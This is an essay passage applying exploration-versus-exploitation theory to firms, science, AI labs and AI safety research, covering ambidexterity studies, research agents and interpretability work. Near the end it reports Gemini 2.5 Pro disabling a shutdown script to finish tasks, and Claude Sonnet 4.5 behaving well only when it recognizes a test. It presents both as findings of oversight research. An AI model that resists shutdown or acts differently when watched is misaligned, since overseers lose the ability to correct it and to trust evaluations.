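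Contact between units helps a company use what its exploratory units find, but it can also expose the explorers to the habits and targets that separation was meant to keep out. In a study of 230 private firms, summarized by Raisch and colleagues, Jansen and colleagues found that separate units contributed to ambidexterity through close informal ties among senior managers and formal arrangements for working across units at lower levels.

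Separate units also change as they succeed. Raisch and colleagues suggest that a growing unit meets more competitors and must put more effort into efficiency. After twenty years, much of Nespresso's work presumably consisted of exploiting the capsule system. A company that keeps a unit it set up to explore could therefore end up with two businesses that exploit.

Stars hired to staff such a unit may perform worse at first. In another study summarized by Raisch and colleagues, Groysberg and Lee examined 1,053 security analysts at 78 investment banks. When star analysts joined a new bank to do exploratory work, their performance fell for at least five years, compared with only one year for those hired for exploitation. Among those hired to explore, the drop was worst for analysts who moved without any of their old colleagues, so a company might do better to recruit a whole team.

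At 3M, individual scientists divided their own time between exploration and exploitation. They could spend 15% of it on projects of their own while keeping their usual jobs, colleagues and laboratories. In the 1970s one of them, Art Fry, found a use for a weak adhesive that another, Spencer Silver, had made several years earlier. Fry knew about the adhesive because Silver had given talks about it inside the company. The result was the Post-it note, which 3M launched across the United States in 1980.

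Shared laboratories and conversations helped in this case, but they may also limit how far people explore. Critics of the contextual design argue that someone who does both kinds of work draws on the same experience and values for each, and so struggles to explore a fundamentally different field. The Post-it note was a new product, but 3M had been making adhesives for decades. The design also depends on what managers let people do. Mom and colleagues studied 716 managers at five large firms and found that those with more authority to make decisions and more connections to the rest of the firm were more ambidextrous.

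Hewlett-Packard is an example of alternation, although it changed its structure in response to problems rather than according to a plan. In the early 1980s its divisions were nearly independent and had developed computers that did not work well together. The company moved more decisions to the center, but by 1990 its committees had become so slow that the founders stepped in to help return power to the divisions. Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive in 1999, centralized the company again, and her successor reversed much of that after 2005. Independent divisions can try more things, while central control makes it easier to standardize and cut costs, and the same divisions took part in both at different times.

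Hewlett-Packard grew enormously over these decades, but nobody knows whether it would have done better with one structure throughout. Alternating has some theoretical support. Siggelkow and Levinthal used a simulation to argue that firms should decentralize temporarily to explore and then bring the parts back together. The change can be expensive, as Ford found when it replaced the Model T.

The designs also require different things of managers. Birkinshaw, Zimmerman and Raisch, in *How do firms adapt to discontinuous change?*, concluded from three case studies that no single set of capabilities suits every firm, because the right set depends on whether the firm separates, integrates or alternates. Many firms mix the designs. Andriopoulos and Lewis (2009), in *Exploitation-Exploration Tensions and Organizational Ambidexterity*, found that five leading product design firms used both separation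 and integration. But they studied only successful, ambidextrous firms, so their results cannot show whether less successful firms had also tried both.

### Whether ambidextrous firms do better

*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (He and Wong, 2004) reported one of the first direct tests of ambidexterity, using data from 206 manufacturing firms. The link between exploratory innovation and sales growth was stronger in firms that also did more exploitative innovation. Sales grew more slowly in firms with a larger gap between the two kinds of innovation. The gap alone is a poor measure of ambidexterity, because a firm that does almost nothing of either kind also has a small gap.

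Junni and colleagues (2013), in *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*, combined earlier studies and found a statistically significant but very small positive relationship between ambidexterity and performance. Kerry and DeSimone give the 2013 study's corrected estimate as a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ambidexterity and performance both follow bell curves, this means that the more ambidextrous of two randomly chosen firms will perform better about 52% of the time. The average may hide larger effects in some industries, since the relationship was stronger outside manufacturing.

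Junni and colleagues also found a stronger relationship in studies that measured performance by people's opinions. This supports a common objection to the research. If one manager at each firm rates how inventive, efficient and profitable it is, optimists will give high marks for everything and pessimists will give low ones. The answers will then be correlated even if ambidexterity has no effect on profits.

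Another objection is that success may cause ambidexterity. A profitable firm can afford a research laboratory as well as an efficient factory, while a firm that is losing money may close the laboratory first. A study that measures everything at one time can't distinguish this from a benefit of ambidexterity. Resources do seem to matter. In a study that Raisch and colleagues also summarize, Cao and colleagues found that among 122 small and medium-sized firms in Chinese high-tech parks, those with plenty of resources gained more from doing a lot of both exploration and exploitation, while those with few resources gained more from keeping the two in balance.

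Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, dealt with both objections better than most. They followed 279 large American manufacturers from 1989 to 2004 and measured performance by market value instead of managers' opinions. To measure exploration, they searched 258,513 Reuters news documents by computer for words from March's two lists. A firm whose news in one year contained 30 words from the exploration list and 70 from the exploitation list would score 0.3.

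The method is crude because journalists' choice of words is only a rough guide to what a firm does. The researchers excluded irrelevant phrases such as "Internet Explorer." They also had people classify the actions of 14 firms by hand, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the word-based scores.

Their measure of performance was the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in the accounts. They took account of the previous year's ratio and used statistical methods meant to stop existing success from appearing as a benefit of exploring. In an industry with average research spending, their estimates imply that exploration changes the ratio by

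0.321x − 0.221x²

where x is the exploration score. The formula gives 0 when x is 0, a maximum of about 0.117 when x is 0.73, and 0.100 when x is 1. The study is therefore much better evidence that too little exploration is harmful than that too much is. The squared term, which produces the fall after the peak, was also only weakly significant.

The effect was larger in industries that spend heavily on research, with little effect in those that spend least. Uotila and colleagues concluded that about 80% of the firms explored too little, as one would expect from March's argument. But that figure depends on where the curve peaks, which is hard to determine because the curve is so flat. Managers also can't use 0.73 as a target, because it is a share of words in the news, not a share of effort. Investors may also overvalue firms with exciting plans, though the researchers got consistent results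 with measures from company accounts.

Kerry and DeSimone defended ambidexterity differently, arguing that earlier researchers had found so little because they treated exploration and exploitation as separate or opposed, when the theory holds that each reinforces the other. They proposed measuring how much of the variation in performance the two explain jointly. Suppose exploration considered alone explains 10% of the variation, exploitation considered alone explains 9%, and the two together explain 12%. The joint part is then 10 + 9 − 12, or 7%, which leaves 3% that only exploration explains and 2% that only exploitation explains. In 53 samples with a combined size of 11,743, the joint part was larger than either of the other two.

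They are right that adding the separate effects would count the joint part twice. But the joint part would also be large if rich firms did more of both activities, or if optimistic managers rated everything highly. Its size therefore doesn't show that the two activities reinforce each other, and the two main objections remain unanswered.

A more recent analysis is less favorable to ambidexterity. In *Ambidexterity and innovation*, Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025) combined 1,034 correlations from 330 studies and challenged the assumption that exploration, exploitation or ambidexterity affects performance directly. Exploration and exploitation seemed to improve performance through innovation, as when a firm's search leads to a new product that sells well. The researchers did not find this for ambidexterity. Their result is surprising if ambidexterity improves performance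 by producing more innovation, but inconsistent measures could have hidden a real effect.

The narrower claim that separate units help firms both explore and exploit has better support. Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity*, analyzed 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations and found that structural separation helps firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation. But a firm might achieve that balance without becoming more profitable.

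Few studies follow firms long enough to test March's claim that the benefits of exploration come late, a shortcoming that Raisch and colleagues criticized in 2009. A later analysis of 52 studies, *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, found that researchers had treated time in so many ways that its effect on the relationship between the two was unclear.

### A concept that covers too much

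Birkinshaw and Gupta (2013), in *Clarifying the distinctive contributions of ambidexterity to the field of organization studies*, warned that ambidexterity is such a versatile concept that its meaning and measurement could become unclear. Researchers have used the term for separate divisions, alliances between firms and the habits of individual managers. They have also used it for production workers who switch between routine tasks and meetings about how to improve them. Under March's definition, both activities are exploitation, because exploitation includes refining existing methods. If these workers count as ambidextrous, so could almost any firm that does two different things.

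Raisch and colleagues describe a stricter standard from O'Reilly and Tushman, who count ambidexterity as a capability only if managers repeatedly and deliberately direct the firm's resources to achieve it. This would exclude a firm that merely owns an old business and a new one. It is also harder to measure, because a questionnaire about how much a firm explores and exploits doesn't measure whether anyone coordinates the two.

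Such questionnaires may also miss the difference between the designs. In *Ambidexterity and Firm Performance*, Zhang (2025) points out that researchers have largely neglected how firms distribute exploration and exploitation internally. In one firm of 100 employees, 10 people might explore full time, while in another firm of the same size everyone explores for a tenth of the time. Both firms devote 10% of their effort to exploration and could get the same score, though the first has a structural design and the second a contextual one. So even with good evidence that ambidexterity improves performance, a company would not know which design to choose.

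### Similar arrangements in science

A foundation that opens a new research institute is doing something like what Nestlé did with Nespresso. The institute can hire unusual people and judge them by its own standards. But Nestlé's senior managers could move money and staff between their coffee businesses, whereas nobody can order universities to adopt an institute's new method. Publication partly makes up for this because scientists anywhere can read the results without waiting for a manager to pass them on, though they may still lack the practical skill to use them.

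A professor with a permanent job resembles a scientist at 3M, but has a larger share of free time in principle and often needs grants in practice. They differ mainly in what happens after a promising result. A company that likes an employee's idea can put a whole division to work on it, whereas a professor has to persuade other scientists, many of whom may work on a rival approach. But if one funder refuses, a professor can apply to another, while an employee whose company refuses may have to drop the idea or leave. Science may therefore be better than a company at keeping an unpopular idea alive and worse at quickly moving many people to a good one.

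Kuhn's long periods of normal research, broken by revolutions, resemble sequential ambidexterity but differ from it in two ways. Hewlett-Packard's managers chose when to reorganize and went back and forth between two kinds of structure, whereas nobody chooses when a scientific revolution happens, and a field seldom returns to a theory it has abandoned. The scientists in De Langhe's model do alternate between exploration and exploitation without central direction, but real scientists may not notice in time that a theory is running out of new results.

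The comparison fails mainly because a scientific field has no senior team. In a company with separate units, senior managers can fund exploration from the established business's profits, stop that business from taking the new unit's staff, and decide when to combine the two units. Scientists who have done well within a tradition have no duty to support its rivals, and they often sit on the committees that decide whether those rivals get funding.

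Research on less senior managers narrows the gap somewhat. Zimmerman and colleagues (2018) found that frontline managers constantly adapted the conditions around their projects to cope with the tension between exploration and exploitation, and concluded that these managers are more central to ambidexterity than the usual account suggests. The head of a laboratory does something similar by protecting a risky project from the demands of a safer one, as does a scientist trained in two fields who brings a method from one to the other. But a scientist caught between two fields cannot appeal to someone with authority over both, as a frontline manager usually can when caught between two sides of a company.

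The three designs therefore apply much better to a single laboratory or institute than to a whole field. An institute's director can set up a separate group, give everyone free time or move the whole staff to a new problem. In a field, the hope of credit partly replaces a director by drawing some scientists to the less popular approach, as in Kitcher's model. Credit gives scientists less reason to combine the results of rival approaches, since the priority rule mostly rewards new discoveries. People who write reviews and textbooks combine some of these results, but they cannot move money or staff in response to what they find.

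## AI companies: improving the current method or betting on another

Senior managers at an AI company can move money, staff and computers from one line of research to another, which nobody can do for a whole scientific field. For several years the largest companies have put most of these resources into one method. They build language models on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and improve them with more data, more computing power and better training. Some well-known researchers have left to try something else. Their departures could mean that the companies explore too little, or only that the current method is worth exploiting and these researchers prefer other work.

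### Why Jerry Tworek left OpenAI

Tworek led the development of o1, a "reasoning model" that OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He left in January 2026 after nearly seven years at the company. He wrote to colleagues that he wanted to explore types of research that are "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

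The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes a podcast interview in which Tworek explained himself at more length. Tworek thinks all the major labs are refining the same transformer technology and selling products that most users can't tell apart. He would rather work on new architectures, or on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its release.

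Tworek put much of the blame on competition, because a company has to look strong all the time to keep its users and justify the cost of its chips. He also thought that researchers now earn so much that they chase quick results rather than risk their jobs. The first reason is close to March's. The second is more surprising, since Levinthal and March drew on studies in which people far above their target took more risks. Perhaps a high salary makes people more cautious than savings do, because they would lose the salary if they lost their jobs.

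The Financial Times interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees and, according to TechBriefly's summary, reported that the company had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT and had refused or cut back requests for resources from researchers on projects outside language models. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E were also short of resources. In December 2025, while Google's Gemini 3 was winning praise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent staff a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT.

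Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company remains committed to long-term foundational research. He argued that combining research with products improves the science by speeding up feedback. He may well be right, but in March's account fast feedback also pulls organizations toward exploitation. More than 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, so OpenAI can find out within days whether a small change to it helps. Developers of a new architecture have no users to learn from and may wait years for a comparable answer.

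The accounts of ten current and former employees aren't enough to establish how much of OpenAI's computing power went to long-term research before and after the shift. Some of the other evidence has little to do with exploration. Sora and DALL-E are products, so giving them fewer resources narrows what the company sells but doesn't necessarily reduce its basic research. Of two other people who left, Andrea Vallone worked on ChatGPT's responses to users in distress, and Tom Cunningham worked on economics and complained of pressure to promote the company.

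Tworek's work on o1, which began a new way of training models, shows that OpenAI could take a research risk and benefit from it. He praised Anthropic, a smaller rival, for its focus and for what it achieved with coding models despite having less computing power. A researcher can reasonably admire a company that succeeded by concentrating and still want to explore.

### Meta and the new companies

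Meta had a separate unit for long-term research, as advocates of structural ambidexterity recommend. Yann LeCun founded the unit, now called FAIR, in 2013. Its researchers developed the first of Meta's Llama language models and PyTorch, software that much of the field uses to build neural networks. In the summer of 2025 Meta made FAIR part of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there. The cuts affected FAIR but spared the new team building Meta's largest models.

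LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to start a company. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

Meta's language models had fallen behind its rivals' by then. Levinthal and March expected poor results to make an organization search for something new, but Meta invested more in the method the leaders were already using. In their terms, it was exploiting other companies' exploration. Copying is much less risky for a company that is behind than betting on an unproven architecture. But if every company copies the leader, the industry ends up with one method, just as Kitcher's chemists all end up using X-rays.

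Investors have replaced some of the lost exploration. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and by September investors had given it $1 billion, although it had no product and did not plan to sell one soon. Investors can take such risks because they can spread their money across several companies. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten companies, and each investment has a 10% chance of returning $20 billion and otherwise returns nothing. On average, the investor gets back $20 billion for the $10 billion spent. If the outcomes are independent, the investor has a 35% chance of losing everything, whereas each founder has a 90% chance of failing.

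But the companies' chances of success probably aren't independent. If the transformer remains the best method for another decade, most of the companies that bet on other methods will fail together. The sums are also small compared with the large labs' resources. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, according to TechBriefly, so $1 billion was about 18 days' revenue. A small company that can't afford to test its method at full scale may fail without showing that the method is bad, just as two chemists may be too few to get the new route running.

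LeCun and Sutskever were also among the most famous researchers in the field before they raised any money. If a large lab cancels a less well-known researcher's project, that researcher may be unable to raise money to continue it. Some of the money pays for work that would otherwise have continued inside a lab, as LeCun's might have at Meta. Investors clearly fund some of the exploration that large labs give up, but whether total exploration has risen or fallen depends on how many internal projects ended without outsiders hearing of them.

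### Whether rapid progress rules out a competency trap

If the labs had fallen into a competency trap, we might expect their progress to slow down, but it has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests of AI models into one index. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming around April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's progress had been about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

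The labs got these gains by improving their algorithms as well as by buying more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

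Algorithmic progress can come from exploitation as well as exploration. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much better data and better models each contributed to progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, mostly because developers refined a familiar method by collecting and filtering text more carefully. The largest models may behave differently, since Patel and Han used only small models and public methods.

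Their experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan's figures suggest how much this stage can matter. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the tests used different settings.

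The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that reasoning models explain both accelerations. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced them, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if a single new method reached them at different times. On this reading, exploration inside a large lab produced one of the biggest gains of the period, and Tworek's team did much of that exploration. METR instead attributes Anthropic's more recent acceleration to AI systems now doing much of the research.

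o1 fits March's definition of exploration because its training method was unfamiliar and the payoff was uncertain. But o1 was still a transformer, so someone who thinks the industry needs a new architecture could regard it as one more refinement.

Fast progress doesn't rule out a competency trap, because an organization falls into the trap by getting better at the old method. Suppose the current method scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while a new one starts at 80 and would gain 20. The new method catches up after two years. If the current method's pace doubles and the new one's doesn't, the new method never catches up. If both double, it catches up in one year. Evidence that the transformer is improving faster than before doesn't show which case applies, since nobody has measured how fast a rival would improve with similar effort.

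The tests may also favor the present method, much as the established disk-drive makers' standards favored larger drives. A model that could learn continually might score no higher than other models on a test that treats each question separately, even though it would be far more useful to someone who worked with it for a year.

Kuhn's account of how routine work reveals its own faults partly applies to AI labs. Kaplan notes that researchers can forecast a model's strength from pretraining results, so a lab has precise expectations and will notice when a model falls short. But an accurate forecast only confirms that the current method works as expected, and an untried architecture might still do better.

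The labs are thus still finding new ways to train models, and it makes sense to keep most people on the current method while it improves models so much. In De Langhe's terms, the theory is far from exhausted. Critics can still make the narrower complaint that the labs neglect other architectures, which rising scores don't disprove.

### When scientists adopt AI

AI also affects how scientists in other fields choose between methods, because they use it in their research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World.

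The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations, and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption is associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists study and 22% less engagement between scientists.

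The gap between adopters and others partly reflects who adopts. Ambitious scientists with good equipment probably take up new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. As Zhao (2026) notes in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, "AI" here also includes early machine learning, so most of the period does not involve chatbots or agents. The narrowing is small, but the incentives behind it look strong. Scientists have little reason to avoid a tool for the sake of variety in the field if it brings them several times as many citations. March's fast learners likewise gain individually while reducing variety in the organization.

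One likely cause of the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it move to subjects that are already heavily studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found the opposite effect when AI supplied missing data. They studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Finding each structure had previously required difficult experiments, and many proteins' structures were still unknown. After AlphaFold, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

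Hill and Stein have so far found no such shift in early drug development. Companies may need more than a predicted structure before they spend money on an unfamiliar protein. Still, AlphaFold removed one obstacle to studying less familiar proteins, whereas a tool that needs large amounts of existing data adds to the advantages of staying with well-studied subjects. A funder that wants AI to widen a field might therefore pay for systems that fill gaps in the field's data.

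### What AI agents propose

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching for papers and running code. Agents can now propose research as well as help with it. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from agents across 12 fields. They gave each agent five related papers, asked for a novel idea, and let most agents search for more papers. In one set of instructions, they asked for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

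Tang and Yang compared the ideas using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then treated the lists as vectors and measured the distance between them, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one another within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
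| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers on the same subjects, and mathematics was the only exception among the 12 fields. Different language models also tended to produce similar ideas, so a laboratory would gain little variety by using several. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas addressed a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. Using an unfamiliar method can be exploration under March's definition, but the agents mostly worked on problems already established in a tradition.

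Some of the difference may come from how Tang and Yang made the comparison. Agents write in a more uniform style than thousands of scientists do, and similar wording could make their ideas look closer together than they are. The second measure used human papers that later cited at least one of the five starting papers. Scientists often cite a paper for a technique or background, so some of these papers may have been about other topics, whereas the agents had to start from all five.

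The keyword measure is a poor test of exploration because it gives high scores to ideas that match what most scientists will be doing a year later, so a truly unusual idea would score badly. Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of similar human papers, and the AI ideas scored about a fifth lower. But when they tested this method on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

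The one large commercial model of the five language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas of all, at 0.518, although their estimated impact was about equal to that of human work. The other four models were fairly small. Larger models might explore more widely, but GPT-5.4's result gives little support for this. Access to a search tool helped more. Agents that could look for further papers moved farther from the starting papers than a model that couldn't, so limited reading may partly explain why the ideas stayed close to those papers.

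### Two agents that settled too soon

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects to carry out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had computers for experiments, and six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The papers' original researchers then graded the results.

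The agents handled the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' first ones, but gave up the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration among three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because it had produced some basic positive results. The other agent rejected each of its early ideas and committed to a negative finding 40 hours ahead of schedule. Each agent used less than half of its budget for model use.

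A weak test is especially harmful to an agent that tries its best ideas first. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that gives each idea one such experiment will drop about seven in ten of its good ideas. It loses the ambitious ones early and ends up with whatever modest claim is left. A gambler makes the same mistake in the bandit problem when the first try is misleading and he concludes from that one failure that the machine is bad.

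The researchers had seen this in trial runs and tried to prevent it. They told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but allowed a second AI to waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. This did not solve the problem. AI reviewers also criticized the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. A human team can behave like this too, but it usually includes someone willing to argue for starting again.

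Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models. The engineering results give reason not to assume that the weaknesses will last, because 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected errors that the agents could not resolve.

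Agents are improving quickly at shorter tasks. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Somebody had already decided what to work on in these tasks, so the figures measure how well agents carry out a plan and provide little evidence of how well they would choose one.

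People still make most of those choices. OpenAI reported in September that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *Atria Dawn* (2026) draws on 769 task records from 56 participants to describe the development of another AI model. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions and guided the exploration. If people keep that role, the narrowness of agents' ideas will matter less, because a person can reject the obvious proposal and ask for another. It will matter more if people are busy and approve the agent's first suggestion.

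### Whether cheaper research makes exploration cheaper

If AI agents do more of the work, a company might be able to try unfamiliar methods at little cost, but the saving depends on how much of an experiment's cost is labor. Suppose a small experiment takes $1,000 of a researcher's time and $1,000 of computing. If agents cut the cost of labor by 90%, the experiment costs $1,100 instead of $2,000, a saving of 45%. A larger experiment that needs the same labor but $100,000 of computing falls from $101,000 to $100,100, a saving of less than 1%.

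Agents should therefore encourage exploration of ideas that companies can test on a small model. They help much less with a new architecture whose advantages appear only in a large, expensive model. Agents also use a lot of computing power, and some OpenAI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen.

The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration depends on the same distinction between labor and computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that gives the two equal weight. In it, the pace of progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing, so a company would need nine times as much labor to triple the pace with the same computing power. Cotra estimates that AI may now be giving Anthropic's researchers the equivalent of a tenfold increase in labor.

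Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for them. He uses a similar formula,

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor and C is the computing power for experiments. Ten times the labor alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both makes it ten times as fast. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. If he is right, computing power remains a scarce resource that exploration and exploitation have to share, and a Tworek with a hundred agents would still have to ask for chips.

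Cheaper research also reduces the cost of exploitation, possibly by more than it reduces the cost of exploration. Agents have learned from existing code and papers, most of which concern established methods. Suppose they cut the cost of a refinement from $100 to $10 and the cost of trying something unfamiliar from $100 to $50. Exploration would then cost five times as much as refinement, even though its own price had halved. A manager with a fixed budget could afford more exploration than before and still have good reason to choose less.

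The economist Joshua Gans has modeled which way that choice will go, treating AI as a tool that fills in the gaps between things people already know. According to the summary of his two papers in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work within well-understood subjects, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel work only when AI is powerful enough to bridge large gaps. In his model, more novelty can slow growth, because scientists who spread out leave knowledge more thinly connected.

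Bazzichi and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion with a model of competing firms. Each firm chooses how different the ideas it combines are. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more if they succeed. AI helps most with these combinations, so a little automation encourages firms to be bolder. But AI also helps their rivals. Under certain conditions, once firms have automated enough of their research, new inventions replace old ones so quickly that no firm profits from a radical invention for long. Firms then return to incremental work, even though bold research has become technically easier.

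The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they emphasize different obstacles to exploration. In Gans's model the obstacle is AI's limited ability, which better AI eventually overcomes, while in the other it is competition, which better AI can make worse. Tworek's complaint about OpenAI fits the second model, since he thought his ideas were feasible but that competition left no room for them. The evidence on agents fits Gans's model somewhat better, because the agents in Tang and Yang's study had no competitors and still stayed close to what they had read. AI companies may face both obstacles, in which case more capable agents would improve the supply of new ideas without giving managers more time to wait for them to work.

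## AI safety organizations: consolidating methods or starting new agendas

An AI company can find out within weeks whether a new model scores or sells better than the last one. Organizations that work on AI safety mostly want to prevent harm from systems that don't exist yet, so they test their methods on today's models and hope the results will carry over. They also disagree about how much time they have. When a safety organization decides whether to improve its present methods or start a new agenda, it therefore has to guess how much time is left and how well its results will apply to future systems.

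### Why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its aim

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. The most ambitious of them want to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, to explain how a model's internal calculations produce everything it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up this aim over the previous year. The team now picks problems whose solution would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

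The team drew this lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hoped each feature would match an idea people could recognize. The team judged its autoencoders by how closely the combination matched the original activity and how few features it used. These scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be for the features to be useful.

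The interpretability team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows anything about a particular person. The team decided that this did not justify so much of the field's effort, and cut back its work on them. Its situation had resembled March's competency trap, but an organization in that trap still gets useful output from its old method, while the team was improving on a measure that nobody had connected to its goal.

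The team also changed course because models had started to do things worth investigating. In Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behavior, the rate fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work that had gone into them.

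### Two weeks, then a test

Google DeepMind still wants some projects to start from curiosity, but it sets rules for them. Researchers should avoid tiny or outdated models and choose a setting that looks important from several points of view, such as the behavior of reasoning models. They then explore freely for a fixed time, which the team tries to keep to two weeks, and stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end they look for a proxy task that could show whether the insight is real. Correctly predicting the effect of some change to the model is enough. If they can't find a task, they should drop the project or allow themselves one extension with its own time limit.

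In one project the team supervised, two researchers compared a reasoning model with the original model it was built from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They guessed that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right points. They had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which was good evidence for their guess.

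The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without analyzing its internal activity.

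Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a good one shows promise within two weeks half the time and within two months 90% of the time. A researcher who gives each idea two weeks can try 26 in a year and will recognize 1.3 good ones on average, ignoring the time spent following them up. A researcher who gives each idea two months can try six and will recognize about 0.5. The short limit does better as long as more than about one good idea in five shows promise within two weeks. But researchers who use it will miss ideas that always need longer, and if every team adopted it, the whole field would miss them.

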